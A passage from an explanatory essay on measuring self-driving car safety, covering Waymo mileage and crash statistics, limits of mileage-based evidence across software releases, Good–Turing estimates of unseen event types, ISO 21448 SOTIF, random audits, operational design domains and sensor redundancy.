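Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has driven most of its miles since release, by carrying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo's June update (2026) put the total through March at a little over 220 million, so at that pace the fleet passed 275 million in early July. Reaching that total meets Kalra and Paddock's first standard only if nobody died. Waymo's summary combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not show whether anyone died. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578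 million.

The evidence is much stronger for serious crashes as a whole. Waymo claims a 95% reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death, or 55 fewer than human drivers would have had in the same areas, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. Even the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate, about 0.029 per million miles, is roughly a seventh of the human rate of 0.21. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over some 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

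These figures apply to the places where the cars drove. Waymo notes that its cities get no appreciable snow, and miles driven in Phoenix, however many, can't bound the crash rate on an icy road in Minneapolis. Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways.

### Software updates

The cars also change. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that the RAND calculation assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Waymo's total mileage combines many software releases. One release introduced a fault that led its cars to pass stopped school buses, and the miles driven before that release could not have revealed the fault.

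One answer is to count only the miles driven on the current release. Waymo has reported driving over 4 million miles a week, and at that rate one release would need about 16 months to reach 275 million. Freezing the software for that long would delay fixes for known defects. The alternative is to assume that a new release is at least as safe as the old one. That may be reasonable after a small change and thorough testing, but miles driven on the old release do not prove it.

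### Estimating how much nobody has seen

A developer may also want to know what share of road events belongs to kinds that the fleet has never met. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, answers this with a simple count. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the quantity the missing probability mass. If *N*₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once among *n* observations, then

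probability that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ *N*₁/*n*

We can see why by setting aside each observation in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the others. An observation looks new only if its kind appears exactly once in the sample, which is true of *N*₁ of the *n* observations.

Suppose a fleet logs 100 unusual events. Sixty involve debris, 25 involve animals and 11 involve broken traffic lights. The other four are a parade, a burst water main, a fallen power line and a rolling roadblock. Four of the 100 events are the only one of their kind, so the next unusual event has about a 4% chance of being a new kind. If unusual events happen once every 10,000 miles, a new kind turns up about once every 250,000 miles.

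The developer needs to know how many kinds exist only to divide the 4% among the individual unseen kinds, which the estimate treats as equally likely, as *Two Questions about Data-Oriented Parsing* explains.

The main difficulty with confident errors is that the log may omit them. If it contains only events that the software flagged as unusual, it will never include a closed ramp that the software classified as open. To catch such errors, people would have to label a random sample of ordinary driving instead. The estimate also depends on how they define a kind of event. Sorting the 25 animals by species, for example, might add several kinds seen only once. The 4% also doesn't measure how dangerous the new events will be.

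*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses a related method based on the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random draws it takes to collect every type of coupon. The study calculates how many recorded highway scenarios a dataset needs so that, with a chosen confidence, it includes every category above a given frequency. By the rule of three, a particular category that makes up 0.1% of traffic has a 5% chance of being absent from 3,000 random scenarios. If there are 100 categories that rare, about five will be absent, and it takes about 7,600 scenarios to have a 95% chance of including them all.

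### The ISO 21448 standard

ISO 21448, a safety standard for car makers, covers "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design cannot handle the situation, such as when a car acts on a wrong but confident prediction.

*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, describes how the SOTIF standard sorts driving scenarios into four classes by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. "Unknown" means unknown to the engineers, regardless of the car's confidence. Engineers look for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour. When they find them, the scenarios move from unknown to known, and the engineers change the design or restrict where the car may drive. They aim to make the set of unknown hazardous scenarios as small as possible.

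A developer must then judge whether the remaining risk is small enough. According to the review, the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating that risk but sets no figures for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. Two companies could therefore follow the same process and accept very different levels of risk.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that finding enough of the triggering events may cost more than any developer can afford if they have a heavy tail, meaning that a great many rare kinds together make up much of the risk. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of hazardous event, and each occurs once in 10 billion miles. Together they occur once every 100,000 miles. Fixing 1,000 of them would take a huge engineering effort and remove only 1% of the risk. The 2019 version of the standard added monitoring of cars in use, which the paper describes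 as essential.

### Asking for help without consulting the confidence score

A system can also hand over cases for reasons unrelated to its confidence, most simply by choosing some at random. If the hospital refers a random 5% of its 8,000 accepted films, the radiologist reads 400 more and prevents, on average, only 14 of the 280 deference failures. Those readings also serve as an audit of the accepted films.

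Continuing the audit helps the hospital notice when conditions change. If the error rate rises to 3%, 100 random checks a week have a 95% chance of finding at least one error in the first week. If it rises to 1%, reaching the same chance takes three weeks. The cases still have to be chosen at random, because a department that skips the checks on busy nights won't learn about errors on those nights. On the road, a person usually cannot answer in time, so a company would have to review recordings afterwards, too late to prevent an error on that trip.

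Fixed limits on a system's use can protect far more people for the same effort, if someone knows where to set them. The standard calls the conditions in which a system is designed to work its operational design domain. A hospital might bar its classifier from reading films of children, whatever the score. If the 500 films from the missing subgroup were all of children, this rule would prevent all 280 deference failures and would require 500 readings. Referring 500 films at random would prevent about 18. Limits also help keep an audit valid by stopping the system from acting on populations that the audit did not sample. But they don't protect against changes within the permitted conditions, and some limits need their own detector, such as a flood sensor for a car that must not drive on flooded roads.

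The third option is to call for help when an independent sensor or model disagrees. Waymo argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that several kinds of sensor are indispensable, not just cameras. If a camera misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, a radar misses 1 in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 100,000. Testing the camera on 3,000 pedestrians and the radar on 300 without a miss would support the two separate rates, but showing the combined rate directly would take 300,000 pedestrians.

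The saving holds only if the sensors fail independently. If something hides 1 pedestrian in 5,000 from both sensors, the combined miss rate is at least 20 times the calculated rate, and a test with 3,000 pedestrians would more likely than not contain no such case. Two models trained on the same data are even riskier, because they can learn the same shortcut. Each extra detector also adds false alarms, and a car that brakes for every one endangers the traffic behind it. A second sensor also doesn't help when the first was right and the mistake came later, as when a Waymo car detected deep water and drove on.
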